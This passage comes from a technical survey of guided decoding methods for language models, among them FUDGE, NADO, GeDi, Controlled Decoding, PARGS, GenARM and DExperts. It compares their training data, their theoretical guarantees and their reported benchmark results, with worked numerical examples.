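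| FUDGE, couplets and topics | 10 million samples from GPT-2 | A program | Three-layer LSTMs | Still runs if the tokens match, but needs new samples to stay accurate |
| FUDGE, formality | Sentences written by people (GYAFC) | People | Three-layer LSTM | Nothing, if the tokens match |
| NADO, keywords | Samples from the base model | A program | Four-layer transformer | New samples and new training |
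| NADO, formality | 80,000 translations by the base model | A classifier trained on GYAFC | Three-layer decoder that shares the base model's encoder | New samples and new training |

PPLM's classifier has to be retrained for each new base model because its input is the base model's hidden states, which mean something different in another model. The choice of labelled dataset also matters, even for the same attribute. When Krause and colleagues compared PPLM with GeDi, they struggled to get good results from a PPLM sentiment classifier trained on IMDb and switched to SST-5. The single sentences in SST-5 may be more like the short passages the classifier scores during generation than IMDb's full reviews are.

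### Correct labels, wrong writer

A guide trained on text by other writers learns how often those writers produced the attribute after a given prefix, rather than how often the base model would. It can therefore steer the base model the wrong way even if every label is correct and the guide learns them perfectly.

Suppose the base model is replying to a forum post and the reply should be civil. Half of its replies open with "With respect" and the other half with "Look". The guide learned from newspaper letters, where nine in ten that begin "With respect" are civil. But the base model learned the phrase from online arguments, where an insult tends to follow, so only two in ten of its replies with this opening are civil.

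| Opening | Base probability | Civil in the letters | Civil in the base model's replies | Probability with the letters guide | Probability under the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With respect | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Look | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Without guidance, 35 per cent of the replies are civil. If guidance applies only to the opening, the guide trained on letters lowers this to 32 per cent, whereas the exact rule raises it to 41 per cent. Guidance at later tokens could recover some of the loss.

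GeDi's toxicity guide had a related problem. Krause and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, although GPT-2 writes mostly non-toxic text. Some steered texts broke off in mid-sentence. They suggest that the guide could not confidently classify a text as non-toxic until the text had ended, so it favoured early endings. Starting from even odds of toxic and non-toxic probably made this worse. They fixed the early endings by adding the class bias of 2.

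A guide can still work on text unlike its training data, because only the ratios between candidate tokens affect the choice. The words that make a film review favourable also make other prose sound positive, and GeDi's film-review guide worked well on book openings. Raters scored unsteered GPT-2 at 3.18 out of 5 for positivity, compared with 3.65 under positive steering and 1.98 under negative steering. Scores for resemblance to a book changed little, from 4.18 without steering to 4.19 with positive steering and 4.02 with negative steering. A guide trained only to predict the next token made the output resemble film reviews more often. Raters thought 16 per cent of its negatively steered texts resembled film reviews, compared with 7 per cent for the guide also trained to classify and 3 per cent for unsteered GPT-2.

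A classifier can also misjudge *finished* texts that come from a different writer than its training texts. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, give the example of a forum where toxic posts contain more grammatical errors than civil ones. A toxicity classifier trained on those posts may learn to rely on grammar, and will then accept a language model's toxic text because it is grammatical. Each prompt also leads to a different distribution of text, so a classifier that works for one prompt may fail for another. Zheng and colleagues propose dividing the training data by source, for example into Reddit posts and newspaper comments, and penalising the classifier for using cues that help in only some sources.

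Training a guide on the base model's own text corrects the guide's predictions of how a prefix will continue, but not a classifier's errors in judging the finished text.

### Training on the base model's own drafts

In NADO, the base model writes many complete texts, and a *checker*, a function that returns yes or no for a whole text, labels each one. The guide then learns from every prefix, as in FUDGE. Because the base model wrote the continuations, the guide learns the success probability that the exact rule requires. No one has to label text by hand if a program can check the texts. The method needs no gradients from the base model or the checker.

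NADO's guide scores the whole vocabulary in one run, while FUDGE runs its guide once per candidate. Meng and colleagues estimate that a decoding step with NADO takes at most twice as long as one with the base model alone.

The guide should also be consistent, with each score equal to the average score one token later. Meng and colleagues prove that errors in a consistent guide do not accumulate along the text. Training on yes-or-no labels does not guarantee consistency, so NADO adds a penalty that requires no labels. If a prefix has a score of 0.3 but the average one token later is 0.4, the penalty is the KL divergence between a 40 per cent chance and a 30 per cent chance (0.023 nats), multiplied by a weight.

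The recipe becomes impractical if the base model almost never succeeds. If one text in a thousand passes the checker, a batch of 32 samples has a 97 per cent chance of containing no success at all, and the guide learns little except to give low scores. NADO's solution is *importance sampling*. It draws the samples from the base model as steered by a partly trained guide, and multiplies each text's loss by

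(probability under the base model) / (probability under the steered model)

Suppose steering raises the success rate from one in a thousand to one in twenty. The guide then gets 50 times as many successes to learn from, but each counts one fiftieth as much on average. The expected loss stays the same, so the guide still learns the base model's success rate rather than the steered model's.

The partly trained guide comes from a *warm-up*, which raises the probability of texts known to meet the requirement without changing the base model's weights.

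### Sentences from keywords

Meng and colleagues tested NADO on CommonGen, a collection of tasks that each require a sentence containing several given words, whose form and order can change. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-2 Large and then froze them. One version receives the keywords as input. The other learned only what the sentences in the collection are like, so all information about the keywords has to come from the guide. For each set of keywords, the base model wrote 32 texts, and a program checked whether each text contained all the words. The researchers measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with reference texts.

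| Base model | Steering | BLEU | Keyword coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the keywords | None | 23.5 | 87.0% |
| Receives the keywords | NADO | 30.8 | 97.1% |
| Does not receive them | None | 3.9 | 8.5% |
| Does not receive them | Warm-up only | 20.9 | 79.7% |
| Does not receive them | Warm-up and NADO | 26.2 | 96.1% |

Human raters also preferred the steered sentences, though by less than one might expect from the BLEU scores. On a scale from 1 to 3, the overall rating rose from 2.37 to 2.47 for the version that receives the keywords, compared with 2.56 for sentences written by people. With the smaller GPT-2 Base, NADO raised coverage by a similar amount, from 76.8 to 85.5 per cent, but BLEU by only one point. Without the consistency penalty, coverage held up but text quality declined with longer training.

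In the version without keywords, warm-up alone brings coverage to almost 80 per cent, so the guide is supplying much of the content as well as scoring the base model's suggestions. Samples from the base model are least useful in this version, and the researchers found that, in practice, they could not train the guide without the warm-up.

Meng and colleagues left FUDGE and GeDi out of this experiment, explaining that both need negative examples, which the collection does not provide. But a comparison with FUDGE was feasible, because the base model's failed attempts are negative examples, and Yang and Klein had already trained topic guides on GPT-2 samples to predict whether a given word would occur later.

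### Does FUDGE mix two distributions?

Meng and colleagues compared NADO directly with FUDGE on translating informal Spanish into formal English. They had the base model write eight translations for each of 10,000 Spanish sentences. The eight were usually identical, so in some runs the researchers got more variety by sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the next-token distribution, and reweighted the samples to compensate. With ordinary sampling, NADO scored 20.84 on BLEU and 0.54 on formality, against 17.96 and 0.51 for FUDGE. NADO's best BLEU score with a higher temperature was 21.04, with a formality of 0.53.

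The researchers attribute the gap to a flaw in FUDGE, which multiplies the base model's next-token probability by a success probability learned from a different distribution of text. The criticism is correct for this guide, which learned from human-written sentences, not the base model's translations.

This flaw does not apply in the same way to the couplet and topic guides, because Yang and Klein trained those on samples from the same GPT-2 that they steered. Some mismatch remained. The couplet guides learned from passages of about 10 to 30 syllables cut out of longer texts, without the earlier context that had shaped them. In the test, GPT-2 was also continuing Shakespeare, whose lines are very different from its usual output. These mismatches are smaller than the one caused by training on another writer's text. FUDGE can be trained on either kind of text, so the flaw comes from the data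 used in one experiment rather than from the method.

It is also unclear how much the mismatch contributed to the three-point BLEU gap, because the methods differ in other ways. NADO's guide receives the Spanish sentence through the translation model's own encoder, while FUDGE's guide receives only the English written so far. NADO also has the consistency penalty. The experiment did not train FUDGE's guide on the same 80,000 translations, which would have isolated the effect of the data.

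NADO still depended on human labels for formality, because its checker was the model that Yang and Klein had trained on GYAFC. NADO applied this model only to complete translations. When human labels are used to train the checker instead of the guide, the same checker can label samples from a new base model without further human work. A reward model trained on human preferences can also serve as the checker.

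The disadvantage is that the guide also learns the checker's mistakes. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their checker may rely on superficial features, such as "uh" or "gonna", and that NADO tends to remove these. In one example, NADO tidied the opening of a question about playing music, but the rest still read "you're your husband playing like in a band, a band?" The base model had made the same mistake, and a guide that only reweights the base model's predictions has trouble correcting its consistent errors.

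### DiNADO: separating the scale from the scores

Halving all of a guide's scores doesn't change the steered next-token probabilities, because renormalising cancels the factor. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiNADO* that this is a problem for NADO's warm-up, which trains the guide only through those probabilities and so leaves the overall scale of the scores undetermined. The scale matters in the main training that follows, which requires scores that match actual success rates.

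In DiNADO, the guide returns relative scores for the candidate tokens and a separate number sets their scale, so the warm-up affects only the relative scores. One version, DiNADO-Soft, learns the scale at every step and keeps the consistency penalty during training. DiNADO-Hard instead calculates each scale from the previous one, which makes the guide exactly consistent, but it performed worse, with a BLEU of 28.9 on CommonGen against 31.6 for DiNADO-Soft. Lu and colleagues explain that if the estimate at the start of the text is too high, later scores can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability.

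Lu and colleagues also changed how the guide uses its samples. A few random samples represent the base model's distribution poorly, especially if many are duplicates, so they keep one copy of each distinct text and weight it by its probability under the base model. The table compares the methods on CommonGen with 4 and 32 samples for each set of keywords.

| Guide | BLEU, 4 samples | Coverage, 4 samples | BLEU, 32 samples | Coverage, 32 samples |
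|---|---|---|---|---|
| NADO | 25.1 | 87.4% | 30.8 | 97.6% |
| DiNADO-Soft | 26.6 | 92.7% | 30.9 | 97.1% |
| DiNADO-Soft, weighted samples | 28.6 | 96.7% | 31.3 | 97.9% |

With 32 samples, separating the scale makes almost no difference here. The improvements matter mainly when samples are scarce, and weighting the samples accounts for more than half of the BLEU gain with four samples. The gain was clearer in the translation task, where formality rose from 0.53 to 0.59 and BLEU barely changed. A third version, DiNADO-Merge, scored even higher on CommonGen, but it trains the base model's own weights, so it no longer steers a frozen model.

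A guide for keywords can work without labelled samples. GeLaTo, a 2023 method that Lu and colleagues include for comparison, trains a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model of sequences, to imitate the base model. It then uses the hidden Markov model to calculate the probability that all the keywords will occur. GeLaTo covered every keyword and had a BLEU score of 32.5 without reranking. Lu and colleagues object that hidden Markov models scale less well than standard language models. The approach also suits only requirements that a program can state precisely, which excludes tone and formality.

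### Learning from the guided model's text

A guide trained only on the base model's samples has the fewest examples where it most needs to be accurate, because it steers the text towards prefixes that the base model rarely writes. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore train the guide in rounds. In the first round, the base model writes four texts per prompt, a reward model scores them, and the guide learns to predict the final score from each prefix. In the second round, the guided model writes the texts and the guide trains on those.

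On multi-turn dialogue, GPT-4 chose the guided model over the base model 77.5 per cent of the time. This was a comparison of the whole method with no guidance, so it does not show how much the second round added.

NADO's importance sampling also uses text from a guided model, but it weights that text so that the guide's target stays the same. Liu and colleagues use no such weights, so from the second round on, their guide learns how well a text will turn out if the *guided* model finishes it. The exact rule uses a different quantity. In the forum example, a perfectly guided model would make every reply civil, however it began. A guide trained on those replies would score both openings 1 and no longer favor "Look".

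## Reward models, value functions and expert pairs as guides

Some qualities, such as helpfulness, are a matter of degree and don't fit a yes-or-no attribute. For these, developers use a *reward model*, which gives each finished text a number. They usually train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, after people have marked the better response in each pair. If r(x) is the reward of text x, the predicted probability that people prefer x to y is

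1 / (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x)))

A one-point lead in reward corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead to 88 per cent. Training depends only on these differences, so adding 10 to every reward would not affect it.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) fine-tunes a model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for KL divergence from the base model. Its ideal result is the distribution

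π(x) = p(x) × exp(λ × r(x)) / Z

where p is the base model, λ is the guidance strength and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. A yes-or-no attribute is a special case. If the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability that the text has the attribute, then at λ = 1 each text has the weight p(x) × p(a | x), as in the target distribution. A frozen base model can aim for the same result if a guide predicts the reward that each prefix will lead to.

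### Controlled Decoding

The guide of Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, is a *value function*. V(s) is the average final reward if the base model continues from the prefix s without guidance. At each step, the method looks for the next-token distribution q that maximises

λ × (average of V(s, v) over tokens v drawn from q) − KL(q‖p)

The solution is

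q*(v) = p(v | s) × exp(λ × V(s, v)) / Z(s)

Rewriting the objective in terms of q* gives ln Z(s) − KL(q‖q*), which is largest when q equals q*. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) derives the same formula by finding the distribution that reaches a target average value with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. There, λ varies from step to step and is zero wherever the base model already reaches the target. *Length Value Model* (2026) applies the formula to predicted length, with a negative strength to make answers shorter.

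Mudgal and colleagues train the value function in two ways. One, CD-FUDGE, follows Yang and Klein's training method but uses numerical rewards as labels and squared error as the loss, so the guide learns the average reward after each prefix. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity assumptions, this training converges to a stationary point of the ideal loss, which compares the guide directly with the true value function. The proof requires the training texts to come from the base model.

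The alternative, CD-Q, trains the guide's scores to be consistent from one token to the next, a condition known in reinforcement learning as the *Bellman equation*. The target for each score is the average of the guide's current scores one token later, or the reward itself at the end of the text. The training texts can come from any source, but training requires the base model's next-token probabilities for every prefix.

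Mudgal and colleagues used a small PaLM 2 model as both the base model and the starting point for the guide. They tried steering blocks of tokens as well as single tokens. To steer by block, the program draws K continuations of, say, 32 tokens from the base model, keeps the one with the highest value and repeats. They compared this with *best-of-K*, which draws K complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

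With length as the reward, block-level CD-Q with K = 6 achieved about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-K with K = 50. Token-level control also worked well for length, but it barely improved on the baselines when the reward was for helpfulness and harmlessness. Block-level control did much better on that reward, though it didn't match best-of-K.

The guides' accuracy probably explains part of this. Given two complete responses from the test data, the reward model picked the one people had preferred 70.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent for CD-Q and 62.9 per cent for CD-FUDGE. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and unfinished responses are presumably harder to judge. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy training data. A single token also usually changes the expected reward of a long answer very little, so the guide's error can easily exceed the real difference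 between two candidates. Blocks can differ more, and the researchers found that shorter blocks gave worse results.

Steering for helpfulness and harmlessness also made the replies longer. When the researchers added a penalty to keep the length unchanged, the win rate fell, so the original improvement was partly tied to length.

A value function describes one base model's continuations, but CD-Q steered two larger PaLM 2 models without retraining and performed about as well as best-of-K on both. This may have worked because models from the same family continue a prefix in similar ways, so transfer to unrelated models is less certain.

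### Expected value and exponential value

Even a perfect value function would not make Controlled Decoding sample from the RLHF distribution. Mudgal and colleagues note that their token-level objective is more restrictive than the sequence-level one. The exact token rule for the sequence-level objective is

p(v | s) × (average of exp(λ × r) over the base model's continuations of s, v)

Controlled Decoding averages the rewards, r, and then takes the exponential, whereas the exact rule averages their exponentials. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the exact rule as a value function, (1/λ) × ln(average of exp(λ × r)).

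Suppose the base model starts with A or B with equal probability. A always earns a reward of 1. After B, the reward depends on a later token and is 0 or 2 with equal probability under the base model. Both openings have an expected reward of 1, so the expected-value rule leaves them at 0.5 each for any strength λ. At λ = 1, the exact rule gives A a weight of e, or 2.72, and B a weight of (1 + e²)/2, or 4.19, which raises B's probability to 0.607.

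| Rule, λ = 1 | A, reward 1 | B, reward 2 | B, reward 0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Expected value | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 1.38 |
| Sequence-level | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 1.46 |

The exact rule favours B because guidance continues after the first token and will usually steer the text to the reward of 2. The expected-value rule scores B as if the base model would finish the text without guidance. At λ = 0.1 the two rules nearly agree, and the exact rule gives B 0.501, but at λ = 3 the exact rule gives B 0.91.

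The two rules can rank candidates in opposite orders. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability that the text is safe. After token C, half the continuations have a probability of 0.9 and half have 0.001. After token D, all have 0.1. Bayes' rule averages the probabilities, which gives 0.45 for C and 0.1 for D. The expected-value rule averages the logarithms, which gives C an effective probability of 0.03 and ranks D higher. The expected-value rule might suit someone who wants to avoid terrible outcomes, but it does not produce the base model's distribution conditioned on safety.

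### Reward models on unfinished answers

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) avoids the extra work of training a value function by using an ordinary reward model as the guide. At each step, it appends each of the base model's ten most likely tokens to the prefix, scores the ten results with the reward model as if they were complete answers, and adds 1.5 times each reward to the token's base-model score. On a dialogue dataset, this raised the average reward by 19.56 per cent over greedy decoding, and GPT-4 judged the steered answers at least as good 64.33 per cent of the time.

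The percentage for reward is hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, and shifting it would change the percentage. The same reward model also both guided and graded the text. Even by this measure, the average reward fell once the guidance weight passed a certain point. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward over coherence.

A more basic problem is that a reward model trained only on complete texts can give prefixes arbitrary scores, as Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*. The training loss compares finished responses, so two models can give every finished response the same score but score the prefixes completely differently. For example, a model could score every prefix zero and give the correct reward only at the end. Guidance would then have no effect until the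 last token, when it is too late to change the answer. Real reward models are unlikely to be this extreme, since a network that has learned to recognise an insult will probably also recognise one in an unfinished sentence. But the training does not ensure that their scores for prefixes are useful.

Rashid and colleagues use a remedy similar to FUDGE's. They cut both responses in a pair to the same length, keep the original preference label, and train the reward model on the resulting prefixes. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefixes' scores gives the probability that a response starting with the first prefix is preferred to one starting with the second. The continuations come from the people or models that wrote the preference data, so this is again a prediction about their text rather than the base model's. However, the guide needs no new samples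 when the base model changes.

Sampling with such a guide still doesn't follow any single RLHF policy. For each length i, the guide defines an RLHF distribution over prefixes of that length, in which a prefix has the weight

p(prefix) × exp(λ × r(prefix))

Rashid and colleagues prove that the probability of the next token is proportional to the distribution over prefixes of length i divided by the distribution over prefixes of length i − 1. If both came from one distribution over complete texts, the probabilities of the longer prefixes that share an opening would sum to the probability of that opening. This requires exp(λ × r) to be a consistent guide, up to a constant factor, and training on preference pairs does not make it one. Calculating the correct prefix scores from a reward model for full texts is as impractical as calculating success probabilities.

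Rashid and colleagues tested their method, PARGS, on summaries of Reddit posts, on dialogue, and on UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions. They scored 100 outputs per method with a separate reward model. For Controlled Decoding, they used the CD-FUDGE version of the guide. DPO, or *direct preference optimization*, fine-tunes the base model on preference pairs.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
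|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 drafts | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |

PARGS clearly beat both rival guides on summaries, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries to theirs about three-quarters of the time. Its lead in dialogue was smaller than the standard errors of about 0.2. Best-of-10 did far better than PARGS on dialogue and UltraFeedback, as it did against Controlled Decoding. DPO scored below the untouched base model on UltraFeedback, so it was probably a weak baseline there.

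Best-of-10 requires nine extra runs of the base model per token. PARGS runs the guide ten times per token, so the extra computation depends on the guide's size relative to the base model. With a guide one twentieth the size of a 7-billion-parameter base model, PARGS added 47 per cent to the computation. When the base model was GPT-2 Large, which is much closer in size to the guide, it added 430 per cent.

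### A reward for every token

As with GeDi, a guide that is itself a language model does not have to run once per candidate. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, define the reward of a response as the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities under a trainable model π_r. Training raises this sum for preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The token rule is then

new probability of v ∝ p(v | s) × π_r(v | s)^λ

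GenARM runs its guide only once per token. On the same hardware, it took 7.3 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with 131 seconds for Transfer-Q, which writes a short continuation for every candidate before scoring it.

Xu and colleagues prove that this form of reward can express any preference a conventional reward model can. Subtracting a suitable term that depends only on the prompt turns any reward r(x) into a log-probability without changing the RLHF distribution. However, the theorem applies to complete responses, and the token rule does not sample exactly from the RLHF distribution over them. Suppose both models give A and B equal probability as the first token. After A, both are certain of the ending, and after B, both choose evenly among ten endings. At λ = 1, the token rule gives A and B equal probability, but the RLHF distribution makes A ten times as likely as B because each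 response that begins with B has a lower reward.

GPT-4 preferred GenARM to ARGS in 65 per cent of comparisons and preferred ARGS in 26 per cent. When the alternative was DPO, it chose GenARM in 48 per cent and DPO in 45 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter guide recovered more than 70 per cent of the improvement that DPO produced in a 70-billion-parameter model. The comparisons did not include Controlled Decoding or PARGS.

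To balance several preferences, GenARM trains a guide for each and multiplies their scores, with exponents that the user can change at any time. *PARM* (2025) replaces these guides with a single model that adapts to the user's chosen weights, and *UniARM* (2026) develops the single-model approach further. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) addresses the choice of weights by calibrating the trade-off between reward and safety cost, then passes the combined score to the user's preferred guided decoding method. Weights set by hand do not always transfer. In experiments for *LLMdoctor* (2026), another token-level method, the ARGS weight had to be cut from 1.5 to 0.4 to keep the text coherent when a small guide steered a larger model.

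GenARM's guide also affects the output in a way unrelated to preferences. If π_r were identical to the base model, the rule at λ = 1 would square every probability and renormalise, turning 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.69 and 0.31. Subtracting a second model can remove this effect.

### Experts and anti-experts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one small language model on text with the wanted attribute (the *expert*) and another on text with the unwanted one (the *anti-expert*). Each step adds the expert's logits to the base model's and subtracts the anti-expert's:

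new logit = base logit + α × (expert logit − anti-expert logit)

An expert pair steers the base model by multiplying each token's base probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, where P⁺ and P⁻ are the two experts' probabilities for the token. Before combining the logits, the program removes the base model's least likely tokens so that the experts can't bring them back.

GeDi makes the same comparison but turns it into the probability of the wanted class, while DExperts uses the odds. The two rules give quite different results for the three words from the GeDi example, with both exponents at 1 and no filter.

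| Candidate | Base probability | P⁺/P⁻ | GeDi score | GeDi result | DExperts result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.2 | 6 | 0.857 | 0.382 | 0.694 |
| dull | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.061 | 0.017 |
| cinematic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.557 | 0.289 |

GeDi's score cannot exceed 1, so a strongly positive word gains at most a factor of two over a neutral one, whereas the ratio in DExperts has no upper limit. Once the prefix has made the class clear, GeDi's unnormalised score barely distinguishes between candidate words. DExperts does not take into account how positive the text already is, so it needs no division by length, but it also keeps steering at full strength when the text already has the attribute.

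In the original tests, DExperts reduced toxicity more than GeDi did and was better at steering sentiment. Given openings that GPT-2 always continued negatively, DExperts wrote positive continuations 36 per cent of the time and GeDi 27 per cent. The anti-expert alone did so 4 per cent of the time, so steering away from negative text is not enough to make it positive. The classifier that graded sentiment was trained on the same film reviews as the experts, which may have favoured DExperts, but human raters also preferred it. Liu and colleagues conclude that combining the models' predictions directly works better than converting them into class probabilities. The comparison doesn't isolate that choice, because GeDi also used a different exponent, filter and training set.

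*Proxy tuning* applies the same arithmetic to instruction-following. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 as the expert in its main experiment, and the same model before chat training as the anti-expert. Adding the difference between their logits to the logits of the untuned 70-billion-parameter model closed 88 per cent of the gap between that model and its chat version, averaged over five tests. The table shows these tests and a separate one with an expert in Python code.

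| Test | Small expert alone | Large model, untuned | Large model, proxy-tuned | Large model, directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic problems solved | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic outputs (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
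| Python functions | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |

Results varied widely between the tasks in this average. Proxy tuning closed only about half the gap in arithmetic, and on Python it scored less than two points above the small expert alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining helps little once a model has specialised in code. Proxy tuning did best where the large model mostly lacked the right style of answering. On written TruthfulQA answers it beat direct tuning, which may sometimes damage a model's existing knowledge.

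There is a close link to the exponential value. If RLHF had tuned the small model perfectly, the ratio of its tuned to its untuned probability for a token would be

(average of exp(λ × r) after the token) / (average of exp(λ × r) before it)

This is the correction in the exact sequence-level rule, so an ideal expert pair would avoid the error of averaging rewards too early. But both averages are over the small model's continuations, and the large model may continue the same prefix differently. If a solution method usually leads the small model to a wrong answer but the large model to a right one, the pair will steer the large model away from it. This could contribute to the weak result in arithmetic.

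*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes the usual need for a shared vocabulary by converting all predictions to bytes. A pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, one tuned and one not, guided an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The guided Llama outperformed both the unguided Llama and the small tuned model.

### When the expert is unsure

The ratio of two models' probabilities for a token doesn't show how confident either model is. If the expert gives the token a probability of 0.6 and the other model gives it 0.1, the ratio is 6. The ratio is also 6 if the probabilities are 0.00006 and 0.00001, although that difference could easily be noise.

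Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CoGATE*, show how this goes wrong in CoSec+, a method for writing secure code. A small security expert proposes a token drawn from its own distribution. The program accepts the token if the base model gives it more than 0.3 times the probability the expert does, and otherwise draws from the base model. For example, if the base model gives the token a probability of 0.1, the program rejects it when the expert is fairly confident and gives it 0.5 (a ratio of 0.2), but accepts it when the expert is almost guessing and gives it 0.01 (a ratio of 10). Hu and colleagues prove that lowering the expert's probability for a proposed token can only make acceptance easier. In the extreme case, where the expert gives every token the same probability, the accepted tokens contain no information about security.

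DExperts adds logits instead of accepting or rejecting proposals, so these proofs don't apply to it directly, but its ratio has the same weakness. If the expert's distribution is flat and the anti-expert's is not, dividing by the anti-expert's probabilities penalises any word to which the anti-expert gives high probability, including ordinary words unrelated to the attribute.

CoGATE uses the expert only when the expert's confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise uses the base model alone. One version measures confidence by the expert's highest token probability, and another by *entropy*, or how spread out its whole distribution is. Hu and colleagues tested both on six code models, using a benchmark with types of security flaw missing from the expert's training data. They measured how often ten attempts at a task included a program that worked and was secure. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder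 with 14 billion parameters, the rate was 41.0 per cent without guidance, 44.2 with CoSec+ and 56.8 with the entropy gate. The entropy gate's other gains over CoSec+ were smaller, between 2.3 and 7.6 points. The highest-probability gate was less reliable, and on the smallest model it did slightly worse than CoSec+.

Hu and colleagues measured the effect of individual interventions by completing programs from the same prefixes with and without the expert's help. On average, that help made the programs worse at a threshold of 0.1 and better at thresholds between about 0.5 and 0.7. Above 0.9, the expert intervened so rarely that the effect vanished.

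## What errors in the guide do to the distribution of whole texts

How much an error in the guide matters depends on what the user needs. A company that must never publish a banned word needs every output to have the attribute. A researcher who samples thousands of polite replies to study them needs the texts to follow the target distribution. Someone who likes the base model's writing may mainly want the output to stay close to it.

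A sampler that follows the target distribution meets all these needs, because every text has the attribute and no other distribution with that property is closer to the base model. But a sampler can meet some of these needs without following the target distribution. In the five-digit example, masking produced only valid strings, but half of them were 00000, when the correct share was one in seventeen. The unguided base model doesn't depart from its own distribution at all, but its texts need not have the attribute.

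Even an output distribution close to the target can produce texts that lack the attribute. If KL(target‖output), the average of ln(target/output) over texts drawn from the target, is k nats, then at least a share e^(−k) of the output has the attribute. A divergence of 0.01 nats therefore allows up to about one text in a hundred to lack it, which might be acceptable for tone but not for a banned word.

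The table gives the conditions under which each founding method would offer each guarantee.

| Method | Every output has the attribute | Output follows the target distribution | Output stays close to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | No guarantee | No guarantee at any step size above zero | The KL penalty and fusion pull the output back, but set no fixed limit |
| GeDi | If the guide is perfect for the base model's own texts | If, in addition, the priors match the base model's rates, the exponent is 1, and there is no length normalisation, filter or greedy decoding | As close as the attribute allows if the output follows the target, otherwise no fixed limit |
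| FUDGE | If the guide is perfect and scores the whole vocabulary | If, in addition, the strength is 1 and the program samples from the full distribution | As close as the attribute allows if the output follows the target, otherwise no fixed limit |

No trained guide is perfect, so in practice none of the methods guarantees anything in the first two columns. Meng and colleagues say that earlier methods, including PPLM, GeDi and FUDGE, lack a theoretical guarantee, need outside labelled data, or both. This criticism is slightly unfair to FUDGE, which combines the two models by the same rule as NADO. The bounds they prove for NADO depend only on the accuracy of the scores, so the same bounds would apply to a FUDGE guide that scored the whole vocabulary.

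### Departures by choice

Some departures from the target come from the settings and would occur even with a perfect guide. The table shows the effect of varying the strength at the first token in the earlier example with tokens A and B. The last column is an average over the output's texts.

| Strength at the first token | A | B | KL(target‖output) | KL(output‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ban on final tokens only) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 1.59 |
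| 1 (exact rule) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 1 | infinite | 1.43 |

Every text in every row has the attribute, so a strength above 1 gains nothing here. It only shifts probability from acceptable texts that begin with A to acceptable texts that begin with B. The 0.18 nats lost by squaring the guide's score would grow to 1.8 nats in a text with ten independent parts, each with this choice and each required to succeed.

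A higher strength can still help if the guide understates the differences between candidates, or if the attribute is a matter of degree, but the gains shrink as the strength rises. When Yang and Klein tuned FUDGE's strength λ on their fantasy word list, raising it from 2 to 4 increased the use of listed words from 0.10 to 0.28 per text. Raising it from 4 to 6 added only 0.02, while grammaticality fell from 0.76 to 0.72.

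For weaker control, there is an exact alternative to a smaller exponent. Suppose a user wants a share r of the texts to have the attribute, and the base model's own rate is Z. Meng and colleagues show that the right factor for each candidate token v after the prefix s is

(r/Z) × h(s, v) + ((1 − r)/(1 − Z)) × (1 − h(s, v))

where h is the success probability. With r = 0.8, the example gives A a probability of 0.31 and B 0.69, and the divergence from the base model falls from 1.20 to 0.53 nats. No positive exponent can produce this mixture with a perfect guide, because at the final token the scores are 0 and 1, and raising them to a power changes neither. Meng and colleagues derive the formula but tested only the case r = 1.

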